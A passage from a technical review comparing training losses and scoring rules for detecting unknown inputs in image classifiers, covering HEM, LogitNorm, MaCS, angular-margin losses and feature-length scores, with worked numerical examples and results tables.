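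In the first row, the correct logit is exactly 0.5 above every other logit, so both margin losses are zero. In the second row, the second class's logit is 0.1 above the correct one, which gives an error of 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.6. The other two logits are at least 0.5 below the correct one, so their errors are zero. The multi-class margin loss is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. Only the error of 0.6 is above that average, so the HEM loss is 0.6.

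The figures in brackets are from Spratling and Schütt. Their formulas have no square root, but you get their figures only by taking the square root of each error before averaging. This changes which errors HEM keeps in the third row. Without the square root, the errors are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and average 0.625 over the four classes, so HEM keeps only the largest. With it, they are 1.22, 0.71 and 0.71 and average 0.66, so HEM keeps all three. The square root also makes the slope steeper as an error shrinks, so training pushes hardest on images that have almost reached the margin. Anyone reimplementing HEM should check the published code before relying on the formula.

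Cross-entropy is lower in the second row than in the first, although the second prediction is wrong. The fourth logit has dropped from 0.1 to −3.5, and this lowers the loss even though the fourth class was never a serious rival. Spratling and Schütt count this as a second flaw of cross-entropy, but it depends on the logits being small. If both rows are multiplied by ten, the losses become 0.02 and 1.31, so the wrong prediction has the higher loss, as it should. Trained networks produce long logit vectors, with an average length of 12.8 in Wei and colleagues' work, so this flaw probably matters much less than cross-entropy's failure to stop at a margin.

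### What the size of the margin controls

HEM sets its margin from the number of training images N:

μ = √(2000 / N)

This gives 0.2 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and about 0.04 for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, it gives 2. Spratling and Schütt reason that a large training set locates the boundary between classes accurately, so a small margin is enough, while a small training set locates it less accurately. Their tests support this, since the network needed a larger margin to reach its best accuracy with 50 images per class.

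On the full CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy barely changed as the margin μ varied by more than a factor of 100. The network can meet a larger margin just by scaling up its last layer, so μ sets the scale of the logits more than any distance between classes. At a margin of zero, where the network only has to avoid ranking a wrong class first, accuracy fell to 90.7%.

The scale still matters if the detector uses the softmax. A large margin produces large logits, which push the maximum softmax probability close to 1 for nearly every input. In Spratling and Schütt's tests, large margins made this probability worse at detecting unknown images, whereas the maximum logit still worked. At the default margin for CIFAR-10, the HEM loss is already zero when the correct logit leads all nine others by 0.2, which gives the correct class a probability of only 12%. Many known images end up with much higher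 probabilities, but these spread over a wide range instead of bunching near 1.

HEM's loss can rise while the network improves. When an error falls from just above the average to just below it, step 2 discards it, and the average of the remaining errors rises. Accuracy on held-out images is therefore a better measure of progress.

### How well HEM detects unknown images

Spratling and Schütt compared HEM with cross-entropy on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and ImageNet-1K. They trained three network designs on each dataset, from one with 20,194 parameters to a vision transformer with 87 million. They usually trained each network five times with each loss, but on ImageNet-1K they trained the two smaller networks three times and the largest once.

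With the maximum softmax probability as the score, HEM had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy in fourteen of the fifteen combinations. Its classification accuracy was about one point lower on average. The plain multi-class margin loss did not improve detection over cross-entropy and usually gave lower classification accuracy, especially with many classes.

The paper plots the fifteen AUROC comparisons but doesn't tabulate the values. The only exact figures for HEM are for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, where halving the initial learning rate raised AUROC from 96.16% to 96.56% and accuracy from 94.73% to 95.32%. This supports Spratling and Schütt's point that training settings chosen for cross-entropy put HEM at a disadvantage, and that some of the lost accuracy can be recovered.

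Other choices favoured HEM. Spratling and Schütt chose its margin rule after measuring detection on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using the same seven kinds of unknown images as the main test. They did not tune cross-entropy for detection in the same way. The overlap with the main test is partial, because that test never paired ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10.

The unknown images were also mostly easy to detect. Four of the seven sets were artificial: random blobs, random pixels, test images with their pixels shuffled, and test images with the phases of their frequency components scrambled. For CIFAR-10, the other three were textures, house numbers and CIFAR-100, and only CIFAR-100 consists of near unknowns. The average over all seven could rise by several points with no improvement on near unknowns such as foxes.

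Spratling and Schütt also tested HEM on uneven training data, removing images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the largest class had 10 or 100 times as many as the smallest. HEM still classified about as accurately as cross-entropy and detected unknown images better. A variant, HEM+, sets a separate margin for each class's logit, with larger margins for rarer classes. It detected unknown images better than logit-adjusted loss, a version of cross-entropy designed for uneven data, but classified known images less accurately.

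### LogitNorm removes the length of the logit vector

LogitNorm, the method that Wei and colleagues introduced, deals with the growing logits directly. It divides the logit vector by its own length before applying the softmax and cross-entropy:

LogitNorm loss = −log softmax_y [z / (τ‖z‖)]

Here ‖z‖ is the length of the logit vector, and τ is a small constant called the temperature. The softmax always receives a vector of length 1/τ, which is 25 for the usual τ of 0.04. Doubling all the logits therefore no longer changes the loss, and the network can reduce the loss only by turning the logit vector towards the correct class.

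The temperature τ has to be small. With τ = 1 and ten classes, the softmax input is a vector of length 1, so the loss is at least 0.80 even when the vector's direction is perfect. With τ = 0.04, the loss can fall almost to zero.

Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each loss and tested them on six sets of unknown images showing textures, house numbers and scenes. They chose τ using random noise in place of unknown images, so the test sets did not influence the choice. The table gives percentages averaged over the six sets.

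| Training loss and score | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, maximum softmax probability | 49.5 | 91.6 | 79.8 | 75.1 |
| Cross-entropy, energy | 26.8 | 93.1 | 70.9 | 81.5 |
| LogitNorm, maximum softmax probability | 15.7 | 96.9 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| LogitNorm, energy | 19.1 | 96.1 | 65.5 | 84.8 |

LogitNorm did this while barely reducing accuracy (94.69% against 94.75% on CIFAR-10), and the CIFAR-10 gain also appeared with two other network designs. The usual comparison, between the first and third rows, overstates what retraining contributes, because switching a cross-entropy network from the softmax score to the energy score requires no training and delivers between 28% and 67% of the improvement, depending on the dataset and the measure. The remaining improvement, which comes from retraining, is still substantial.

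The gain also varied a lot between test sets. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, FPR95 fell from 67.9% to 13.9% on one set of scenes, but on another, Places365, it fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. None of the six sets was chosen to resemble the known classes closely, so these results provide little evidence about near unknowns.

### Two explanations for LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues credit the normalisation. They argue that cross-entropy makes networks overconfident by rewarding longer logit vectors, and that LogitNorm removes this reward, so training improves only the vector's direction.

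Spratling and Schütt think the low temperature matters more than the normalisation, because it makes LogitNorm behave like a margin loss. Suppose that, after normalisation, the correct logit leads each of nine others by 0.2. Dividing by a temperature of 0.04 turns this into a lead of 5, and the loss is 0.06. A lead of 0.5 becomes 12.5, and the loss is 0.00003. The image then has almost no effect on the weights, although the lead before division could still grow to about 1.05. On this view, detection improves because the network stops learning from images once their lead is large enough. They think normalisation still helps by keeping training stable at low temperatures, where ordinary cross-entropy fails to train.

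The existing results can be sorted by whether each loss fixes the length of the logit vector and whether it stops early.

| Loss | Fixes logit length | Stops early | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | No | Baseline |
| Cross-entropy plus a penalty on logit length | No | No | Worse than baseline |
| LogitNorm, τ = 0.04 | Yes | Yes | Better |
| LogitNorm, τ = 1 | Yes | No | Worse than at τ = 0.04 |
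| HEM | No | Yes | Better |
| Multi-class margin | No | Yes | No better than baseline |

HEM is the best evidence for Spratling and Schütt's view. It leaves the logits unnormalised, and on average it detected unknown images slightly better than LogitNorm in their tests, so normalisation can't be necessary. The temperature results also support their view, since the normalisation is identical at every τ. But Wei and colleagues attribute those results to the large loss that remains at a high temperature, which the network can't remove and which makes training harder.

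The multi-class margin loss also stops at a margin but did not improve detection, which is evidence against a simple version of the early-stopping account. Spratling and Schütt reply that it stops before the network has learned enough. This is plausible with 100 or 1,000 classes but less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the multi-class margin loss and HEM reached nearly the same accuracy at a margin of 0.2. Comparing the two losses' AUROC on CIFAR-10 at the same margin would help test this explanation.

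Small logits alone are not enough to detect unknown inputs. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on logit length to cross-entropy, the average length of the logit vector fell to 1.90 for known images and 1.74 for unknown images of house numbers. AUROC averaged over the six test sets fell from 91.6% to 73.3%. With LogitNorm, the average lengths were 1.48 and 0.49, so the known vectors were about three times as long as the unknown ones.

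That ratio is odd, because the LogitNorm loss ignores the length of the logit vector. Length does matter at test time, when the detector applies the softmax to the raw logits. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 0.49 can't give any class a probability above about 16%. Much of LogitNorm's success with the softmax score therefore seems to come from a difference in length that the loss does not reward. The familiarity hypothesis would explain why unknown vectors are shorter, but neither it nor the two accounts explains why the ratio rises from 1.2 under cross-entropy to 3 under LogitNorm.

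Two experiments would better distinguish between the accounts. The first would train with ordinary cross-entropy but skip any image whose logit margin has passed a set value. This adds only early stopping, so if detection rose to LogitNorm's level, stopping would be sufficient. The second would normalise the logits but use a loss that keeps rewarding a better direction at full strength until the direction is perfect. If that also matched LogitNorm, stopping would not be necessary. Both experiments should compare networks of equal accuracy and report the maximum logit as well as the softmax score, because changing the scale of the logits can by itself alter the softmax ranking.

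HEM and LogitNorm differ only slightly in detection. Spratling and Schütt found a larger difference in continual learning, where a network learns new classes in stages and tends to forget the old ones. LogitNorm did very poorly there, while HEM beat cross-entropy in 11 of 16 tests. This matters if an engineer plans to collect flagged inputs and later train the network on them as new classes.

### A margin between known images and outlier examples

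HEM and LogitNorm use only training images from known classes. *Improving out-of-distribution detection by enforcing confidence margin* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) presents Margin-bounded Confidence Scores (MaCS), which puts the margin between known images and outlier examples, which are training images from outside the known classes. MaCS builds on outlier exposure, which trains the network to classify known images as usual and to give outlier examples equal probabilities for all classes.

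MaCS fine-tunes an already trained network for up to ten epochs. Each batch contains N known images and N outlier examples, and the program takes the maximum softmax probability of each. It then compares every known image i with every outlier example j:

D = (1/N) × sum over all pairs of max(0, s_i − s_j)²

where s_i and s_j are the two probabilities. The extra loss is max(0, m − D), so it disappears once D reaches the margin m. Training adds half of it to the outlier exposure loss.

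Tamang and colleagues designed MaCS to correct what they call score explosions, in which an outlier example scores higher than a known image. The formula does this only indirectly. Suppose two known images score 0.9 and 0.8, and two outlier examples score 0.2 and 0.95. The pairs with the first outlier example contribute 0.49 and 0.36. The pairs with the second contribute nothing, because the outlier example scores higher in both. D is therefore 0.425, and with m = 0.5 the extra loss is 0.075. The slope of this loss with respect to the 0.95 is zero, so the loss does not lower the one score that causes the wrong rankings. It can help by raising the known scores, but outlier exposure has to lower the 0.95.

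The formula also divides a sum over N² pairs by N. With the experiments' values of N = 128 and m = 0.5, a gap of 0.06 in every pair would remove the extra loss. If the sum were divided by N² instead, the gap would have to be 0.71, which seems closer to the stated aim.

The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, on test sets of textures, scenes and house numbers. The average excludes house numbers where they were the known data. ImageNet-32 is ImageNet-1K with its images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

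| Known data | Outlier exposure | MaCS, m = 0.5 | MaCS, best m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.65 | 98.79 | 98.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.51 | 89.43 | 90.93 |
| ImageNet-32 | 88.76 | 91.49 | 91.49 |

The m = 0.5 column is the safer guide, because Tamang and colleagues chose the best m separately for each test setting. On CIFAR-100, the gain with the fixed margin is 0.9 points, and MaCS did worse than outlier exposure on one of the scene sets (95.8% against 97.0%). FPR95 fell from 42.1% to 41.5% with the fixed margin and to 37.5% with the best one. The gain on ImageNet-32 is larger, but an earlier method that trains on outlier examples with the energy score had already reached 90.88% there.

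Tamang and colleagues also tested LogitNorm. Its AUROC of 96.7% on CIFAR-10 agrees with Wei and colleagues' result, but its classification accuracy was 59.8%, whereas Wei and colleagues reported 94.7%. A gap that large suggests an error in the reimplementation or the accuracy measurement, so it is weak evidence that LogitNorm harms classification.

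## Setting angular margins and keeping the length of the features

An angular margin depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so the network has to turn an image's features towards the right class to meet it. It can't just enlarge its weights or features, as it can with a margin between logits. But the usual angular losses ignore the length of the features, and that length often helps to tell known inputs from unknown ones.

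Without a bias, each logit is a product of three numbers:

z_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ_k

Here ‖w_k‖ is the length of class k's row of W, ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector h, and θ_k is the angle between w_k and h. If every row has length 1, the clear husky from the first table, with logits of 9, 4 and 2, could have a feature vector of length 18 at 60° to the husky direction, 77° to malamute and 84° to tabby. The fox, with logits of 5, 0 and −2, could have a feature vector of length 10, also at 60° to the husky direction. Because the two images have the same angle to the husky direction, their husky logits differ only because their feature vectors differ in length.

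### The losses built for face recognition

Angular margins come from face recognition. Engineers train a network to classify the people in a training set, then use it on people outside that set by measuring the angle between the features of two photographs. This angle does not depend on the length of the features, so engineers lose little by discarding the length.

L-Softmax (2016) multiplied the angle to the correct class by a whole number before taking the cosine, so an image at 20° might count as if it were at 40°. SphereFace (2017) kept this multiplication and fixed the rows of W at length 1. CosFace (2018) and ArcFace (2019) rescale the features to length 1 as well, multiply every cosine by a scale s, and replace the multiplied angle with a simpler margin m. CosFace subtracts m from the cosine of the correct class:

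CosFace loss = −log { exp[s(cos θ_y − m)] / (exp[s(cos θ_y − m)] + sum over k ≠ y of exp[s cos θ_k]) }

ArcFace instead adds m to the angle, using cos(θ_y + m) in place of cos θ_y − m. Both methods apply the margin only during training because it requires the correct label.

*Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) uses the same formula as CosFace, with m = 0.35, and explains why the features need a fixed length. If the length can vary, a margin in the loss may not produce a wide angle. A gap of 10.5 between two logits requires a cosine difference of 0.35 if the features have length 30, but only 0.035 if they have length 300.

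With s = 30, the husky at 60° has a correct-class logit of 30 × 0.5 = 15. An ArcFace margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, increases the angle to 89° and cuts the logit to 0.7. A CosFace margin of 0.35 cuts the logit to 4.5.

| Training loss | Husky logit | Malamute logit | Tabby logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled cosines, no margin | 15 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.0002 |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.31 |
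| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.00 |

Without a margin, this image has little further effect on training. With either margin, it counts as misclassified, and training keeps turning its features towards the husky direction. CosFace subtracts 10.5 from the correct logit at every angle. ArcFace subtracts 14.3 at 60° but only 3.7 at 0°, so its penalty is smaller for images that are already well aligned.

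### What the scale and the margin control

The scale multiplies the cosines so that their range is wide enough for the softmax to produce probabilities near one, as LogitNorm's low temperature does for normalised logits. The margin sets how much better the correct class must fit the image than the other classes do. Together, the scale and margin determine how small the angle between an image's features and its class's weight vector must be before the image stops affecting the weights.

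Suppose there are ten classes and an image's features are at right angles to the nine wrong class directions. The table gives the angle between the features and the correct class direction at which the loss falls to 0.01.

| Scale | Margin | Angle at which the loss reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Never (0.06 at 0°) |
| 10 | None | 47° |
| 30 | None | 77° |
| 30 | CosFace, 0.35 | 55° |
| 30 | ArcFace, 0.5 | 48° |
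| 30 | CosFace, 0.9 | Never (0.37 at 0°) |

If the scale is too large for the margin, the loss almost disappears while the features are still far from their class direction. With a scale of 30 and no margin, this happens when they are still 77° away. If the scale is too small or the margin is too large, some loss remains even when the features are perfectly aligned, so training keeps adjusting the network for images that need no further change. Wilkinghoff and Kurth (2023) describe both failures in *Why do Angular Margin Losses work well for Semi-Supervised Anomalous Sound Detection?* and note that this remaining loss hinders convergence.

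The second and fifth rows are almost the same, so a smaller scale can have much of the effect of a margin. *AdaCos* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale and margin both strongly affect training and face recognition accuracy, and proposed adjusting the scale automatically instead of tuning both by hand. AdaCos starts with s = √2 × log(C − 1), which is 3.1 for ten classes. At each later step, it takes the median angle between the images in a batch and their own class directions, capped at 45°, and chooses s so that an image at this angle gets a probability of about one half. As the angles shrink, the scale falls relative to the competition from wrong classes, so the loss still pushes the typical image towards its class direction.

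Letting the network learn the scale can fail. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* reports that once the loss includes a margin, a learned scale does not increase and the network converges very slowly.

### What fixing the feature length throws away

If a detector also rescales the features at test time, the husky and the fox both get a husky logit of 15, so the maximum logit can't separate them. It separated them easily when the features kept their lengths. The maximum softmax probability does slightly worse, because it is higher for the fox, which is further than the husky from the malamute and tabby directions.

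In *Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection with Additive Angular Margin Loss*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy found that detection was poor with an ArcFace-style margin, and attributed this to the loss of feature length. They kept the margin in training but did not rescale the features at test time. This improved AUROC by 3.42% and AUPR by 6.26% with existing detectors, including the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, which relates the share of flagged inputs that are correctly flagged to the share of targets caught.

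The result supports restoring the length, but it doesn't show that the margin helped. *T2FNorm*, by Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, makes the same change between training and testing without a margin. During training, it divides the features by their length, multiplies them by 10 and passes them to an ordinary linear layer. At test time, it repeats these steps to classify an image, but skips only the division by length when computing the detection score.

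Regmi and colleagues compared T2FNorm with cross-entropy and LogitNorm, which normalises the logits instead. The table shows average feature lengths for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and its FPR95 when the maximum softmax probability is used as the detection score, averaged over nine sets of unknown images.

| Training | Length, known | Length, unknown | Ratio | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.1 | 53.4% |
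| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.8 | 22.1% |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.0 | 19.7% |

Rescaling the features for the detection score as well raised T2FNorm's FPR95 from 19.7% to 48.7%, only about five points better than cross-entropy, so nearly all of its gain on this test depends on using the feature length. T2FNorm doubled LogitNorm's ratio of average feature length between known and unknown inputs but lowered FPR95 by only 2.4 points, because errors depend on how much the two groups' lengths overlap, not on their averages.

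The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell from 78.9% to 68.2% and AUROC rose from 79.0% to 83.2%. Classification accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on both datasets. The nine test sets include near unknowns, such as CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 network, but the averages do not show how much of the gain came from them.

T2FNorm was also less sensitive to the choice of score. Averaged over three network designs trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 with the energy score was 20.1%, compared with 34.5% for cross-entropy and 55.3% for LogitNorm. Wei and colleagues had found 19.1% for LogitNorm with the energy score, so how well the two work together seems to depend heavily on the training settings or the test images.

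As with LogitNorm, feature length becomes more informative when the loss doesn't depend on it. Regmi and colleagues explain the shorter features of unknown images much as the familiarity hypothesis does, but this again doesn't explain why the ratio grows. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, may be part of the reason. Training counteracts this shrinkage for the responses used to classify known images, but not for responses that only unknown images would trigger. If this is right, the ratio should be smaller in networks trained without weight decay.

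Noh, Jeong and Lee, in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, offer a probabilistic explanation. They treat the logit as proportional to the probability of class c given that the input is known, which they write as a fraction:

P(c | x, known) = P(c, known | x) / P(known | x)

The cosine is also a fraction, with the feature length in its denominator. They infer that the length is proportional to the probability that the input is known, because neither denominator depends on the class. The inference is weak, since two equal fractions need not have proportional denominators and a cosine, unlike a probability, can be negative.

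The experiments by Noh and colleagues are more convincing. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the feature lengths of known images and images of house numbers overlapped heavily, but with a cosine loss they overlapped very little. When the researchers blended CIFAR-10 images with images of house numbers, the features became shorter as the share of house numbers rose.

### Scoring by cosine, by length or by both

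Some detectors leave the length of the features out of the detection score. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) trains a network with scaled cosines and no margin, and uses the largest cosine as the score. The network predicts a separate scale for each image from its features, but the score does not include that scale. The method has no settings to tune on unknown images. It did much better than earlier methods in a test where those methods had to tune their settings on a different kind of unknown image from the kind they were tested on.

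The change lowered a Wide ResNet's accuracy from 81.0% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100, but by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping a standard network for classification if the difference matters.

*Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (2021) scores each image by the distance from its normalised features to the nearest normalised class prototype. This amounts to the same thing, because for two vectors of length 1

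squared distance = 2 − 2 cos θ

so the nearest prototype is also the one with the largest cosine, and both scores rank images identically.

If the rows of W have nearly equal lengths, as they tend to after long training, the maximum logit is roughly the largest cosine times the feature length. Zhang and Xiang, in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured these two parts separately. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with either an ordinary linear last layer or a cosine layer that normalises the features and weights during training. They also tried three losses, including focal loss, which gives more weight to hard-to-classify images, and centre loss, which penalises the distance between each image's features and the average for its class. The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over six sets of unknown images.

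| Last layer | Loss | Largest cosine | Feature length | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Cross-entropy | 81.8 | 56.9 | 81.0 |
| Linear | Focal | 81.5 | 43.9 | 80.2 |
| Linear | Centre | 79.0 | 64.9 | 79.0 |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 84.1 | 76.4 | 82.5 |
| Cosine | Focal | 90.9 | 69.9 | 83.4 |
| Cosine | Centre | 77.4 | 89.9 | 89.6 |

With a linear layer, feature length was a poor signal. Under focal loss it did worse than chance, because unknown images tended to have longer features than known ones. Under cross-entropy, the largest cosine did slightly better than the maximum logit, so multiplying by the length did not help. The maximum logit beat the softmax score (76.2%) by almost five points on this network, but so did the largest cosine, which does not use length. This complicates Wang and colleagues' explanation that the maximum logit works because it is sensitive to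 length.

The cosine layer raised the AUROC of feature length by 19.5 points under cross-entropy without a margin. Zhang and Xiang suggest that a linear layer lets the network reduce its loss by lengthening the features of easy images while neglecting hard ones. Length then partly measures how easy a known image was to fit. With a cosine layer, lengthening the features does not reduce the loss.

Whether feature length or the cosine worked better depended on the loss. Centre loss makes the features within a class more compact, so their lengths are more similar, and a detector can set its length threshold just below the narrow range that known images occupy. Focal loss brings the class averages closer to their class directions, which favours the cosine. An angular margin acts only on direction, so by itself it does not train the network to make the lengths of known features more alike.

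Zhang and Xiang's first method, DML, adds the two parts instead of multiplying them:

DML = λ × largest cosine + feature length

They put the parts on a common scale using known data and chose λ using random noise in place of unknown images. On the ordinary cross-entropy network, this raised AUROC only to 82.3%. A second version, DML+, takes the cosine from a network trained with focal loss and the length from another trained with centre loss, both with cosine layers. It reached 91.6%, compared with 85.7% for LogitNorm, but required training and running two networks. The centre-loss network alone reached 89.8%, so it is the better choice when computing power is limited.

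Noh and colleagues also combine two signals, feature length and Mahalanobis distance. They divide the first by the second, so an image scores high if its features are long and close to a class average. They compute the distance at several depths in the network and multiply the results. They normalise the last layer's features before computing the distance there, because otherwise the distances of known and unknown images overlapped heavily. In every comparison on a DenseNet, the combined score beat ODIN, an earlier detector that slightly alters each image before scoring it.

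### When length misleads

A detector that flags images with short features can wrongly flag known objects that are half hidden, and it can also accept unknown images whose features are long. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that images no person could recognise can still activate a network's filters, and that cross-entropy increases the length of the final features. It therefore measures length in the block of layers that best separates known images from altered copies of them. Choosing the block this way requires no real unknown images, but the choice depends on how well the altered copies represent them.

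Feature length is also weaker at detecting textures. Zhang and Xiang trained a ResNet-50 with a cosine layer on ImageNet-1K. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, scoring by length gave an AUROC of 97.9%, and scoring by the largest cosine gave 93.8%. On textures, length gave 85.2% and the cosine 94.4%. Textures are usually classed as far unknowns, so an image can look very different from the known classes and still produce long features.

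Length can also have the opposite effect. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, using the Mahalanobis distance as the score. The model accepted 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a set of photographs chosen to contain no ImageNet class. Another vision transformer, with 84.5% accuracy, accepted only 31.3%.

They traced the problem to the assumption that features in every class have the same spread. In SwinV2-B, feature length varied widely between classes and within them. Suppose two classes have average lengths of 10 and 30, and images typically stray from their class average by a tenth of its length. The typical deviation is then 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. A single estimate for both falls between 1 and 3, so known images with long features look too far from their class average and those with short features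 look too close.

Unknown images with short features also had small Mahalanobis distances, so the detector accepted many of them. Short features make an image more likely to be rejected under the maximum logit, but here they made it more likely to be accepted under the Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling the features of unknown images. Detection improved when they lengthened the features and worsened when they shortened them. The same effect explains why this kind of detector often accepts plain black images, which activate the network very little.

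Dividing the features by their length before computing the distance largely removed the problem. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 ImageNet models and found consistent improvements without retraining any of them. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that normalising the features also substantially improved the detection of far unknowns by a detector that estimates how probable each feature vector is under the known data. Without normalisation, the detector could rate a clear photograph of a cat as improbable merely because its feature vector was unusually long.

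Whether to keep or normalise feature length therefore depends on both the training and the score. Length is most useful when the network has trained with normalised features or logits and the score treats short features as suspicious. For distances to class averages, normalising first is safer, particularly with a pre-trained network whose feature lengths vary a lot between classes. An engineer can check that variation using only known data. Some methods also train for a difference in length, as *GEODE* (2026) does with synthetic unknown features.

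### How much the margin itself adds

Much of the evidence for angular margins comes from comparisons that change several things at once. *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss* (Lin and Xu, 2019) applied the CosFace loss to dialogue systems, where an intent is what the user wants, such as playing music or booking a flight. A system trained on a fixed list of intents should notice requests outside that list.

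They trained a small recurrent network with s = 30 and m = 0.35, then applied the local outlier factor to its features. This factor compares how densely training examples surround a new input with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. If the neighbours' surroundings are on average three times as dense, the factor is 3, and the input is probably an outlier.

The two datasets were SNIPS, with seven intents from different domains, and ATIS, with 18 intents that all concern air travel. Lin and Xu hid some intents during training and treated them as unknown in the test. The table gives the F1 score in per cent for unknown intents, averaged over ten runs. Both columns use the local outlier factor.

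| Dataset | Share of intents known | Trained with cross-entropy | Trained with CosFace loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 25% | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| SNIPS | 50% | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| SNIPS | 75% | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| ATIS | 25% | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| ATIS | 50% | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| ATIS | 75% | 38.9 | 39.6 |

The gains are up to 14.7 points on SNIPS, but only 0.7 to 2.3 points on ATIS. Lin and Xu attribute the low ATIS scores to the similarity of its intents, such as "flight" and "flight number", so the loss helped least with near unknowns. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the margin from the effects of the normalisation and the scale, because the cross-entropy network had none of the three. The network is a small one from 2019, so the absolute scores don't show how well current language models do on this task.

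Wilkinghoff and Kurth studied how to detect machine faults from abnormal sounds when the only training recordings are of normal machines. Their detector learns features by classifying these recordings by machine type, operating state and similar labels. It flags a new recording if its features are at a wide angle to those of normal recordings from the same machine. This task differs from detecting an unknown class because an abnormal sound still comes from a known machine.

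Despite the title of their paper, they set the margin to zero and used AdaCos to adjust the scale. They prove that this loss still makes classes compact. Because the squared distance between normalised vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, each training step pulls a recording towards its own class centre and pushes it away from the others. The push from a wrong class is proportional to the probability the network gives that class, so it is strongest for the wrong classes whose centres are closest to the recording.

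The number of classes mattered more than the form of the loss. The table gives AUROC in per cent on the evaluation recordings from a 2022 competition on detecting abnormal machine sounds. The compactness loss only pulls recordings towards their class centre.

| Loss | Classes in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 1 | 50.9 |
| Compactness | 7 | 59.3 |
| Compactness | 42 | 66.3 |
| Compactness | 342 | 70.9 |
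| Compactness plus cross-entropy | 342 | 71.9 |
| AdaCos | 342 | 73.2 |

Splitting the same recordings into 342 classes instead of treating them as one raised AUROC by 20 points, and replacing the combined loss with AdaCos added another 1.3 points. On the evaluation recordings from the 2023 competition, the combined loss and AdaCos scored nearly the same (67.2% and 67.0%).

Wilkinghoff and Kurth attribute the effect to factory noise. Training a network to distinguish many machines and settings teaches it to ignore the noise they all share, whereas training it on one class does not push it to treat the machine differently from the noise around it. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that classifiers learn only the distinctions their training requires. Wilkinghoff and Kurth acknowledge that, by the same reasoning, a network may never learn to isolate the machine if each class has its own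 background noise, because it can use the noise to classify.

A small experiment with medical images comes closer to isolating the margin's effect. In *Learning Large Margin Sparse Embeddings for Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, Liu, Xu and Zhang (2023) trained networks on four of eight blood cell types and treated the other four as unknown. Adding a CosFace-style margin, a learned scale and a fixed threshold logit raised AUROC from 84.7% to 85.4%, averaged over five splits of the types. Even this small gain may not come from the margin, because the paper gives its value as −0.1, which in the printed formula loosens the requirement on the correct class instead of tightening it. The sign may be a misprint, so anyone reproducing the result should check it first.

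### Margins for rare classes

A single margin for all classes can be a poor choice when some classes are rare. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, address this problem in medical images, where a few common conditions often supply most of the training data. In such data, feature length often rises with class frequency. A detector that relies on length may therefore flag rare diseases that it was trained to recognise. MARVEL normalises the features for this reason and sets its margins by class size:

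margin against class c = τ × log(n_c / n_y)

where n_y and n_c are the numbers of training images in the correct class and the rival class. Training adds this margin to the rival's logit. If a rare disease has 10 images and a common one has 500, then with τ = 1 the common disease gets an extra 3.9 when the image shows the rare one. In the opposite case, the rare disease's logit falls by 3.9. This moves the boundary away from the rare class and gives it more room.

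MARVEL averages three classifiers with τ set to 0, 1 and 2. All three have an extra output for unknown images, and a fourth classifier only separates known images from unknown ones. The outlier examples used to train these outputs are everyday photographs from ImageNet.

The three main classifiers use a variant of the cosine logit that allows curved boundaries between classes. The printed formula keeps every logit between −1 and 1, a range too narrow for the softmax and much smaller than a margin of 3.9. The published code presumably rescales the logits, and a reimplementation would have to do the same.

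Anudeep and Sundaresan tested MARVEL on images of retinas, skin lesions and colon tissue, with the largest class 50 times the size of the smallest. They compared it with five other methods that train on outlier examples, and its average AUROC was the highest on all three datasets, at between 87% and 91%. These averages combine very different tasks:

| Known data | New classes, AUROC | New classes, FPR95 | Everyday photographs, AUROC |
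|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 59.9% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| Skin lesions | 54.0% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| Colon tissue | 69.2% | 83.9% | 99.9% |

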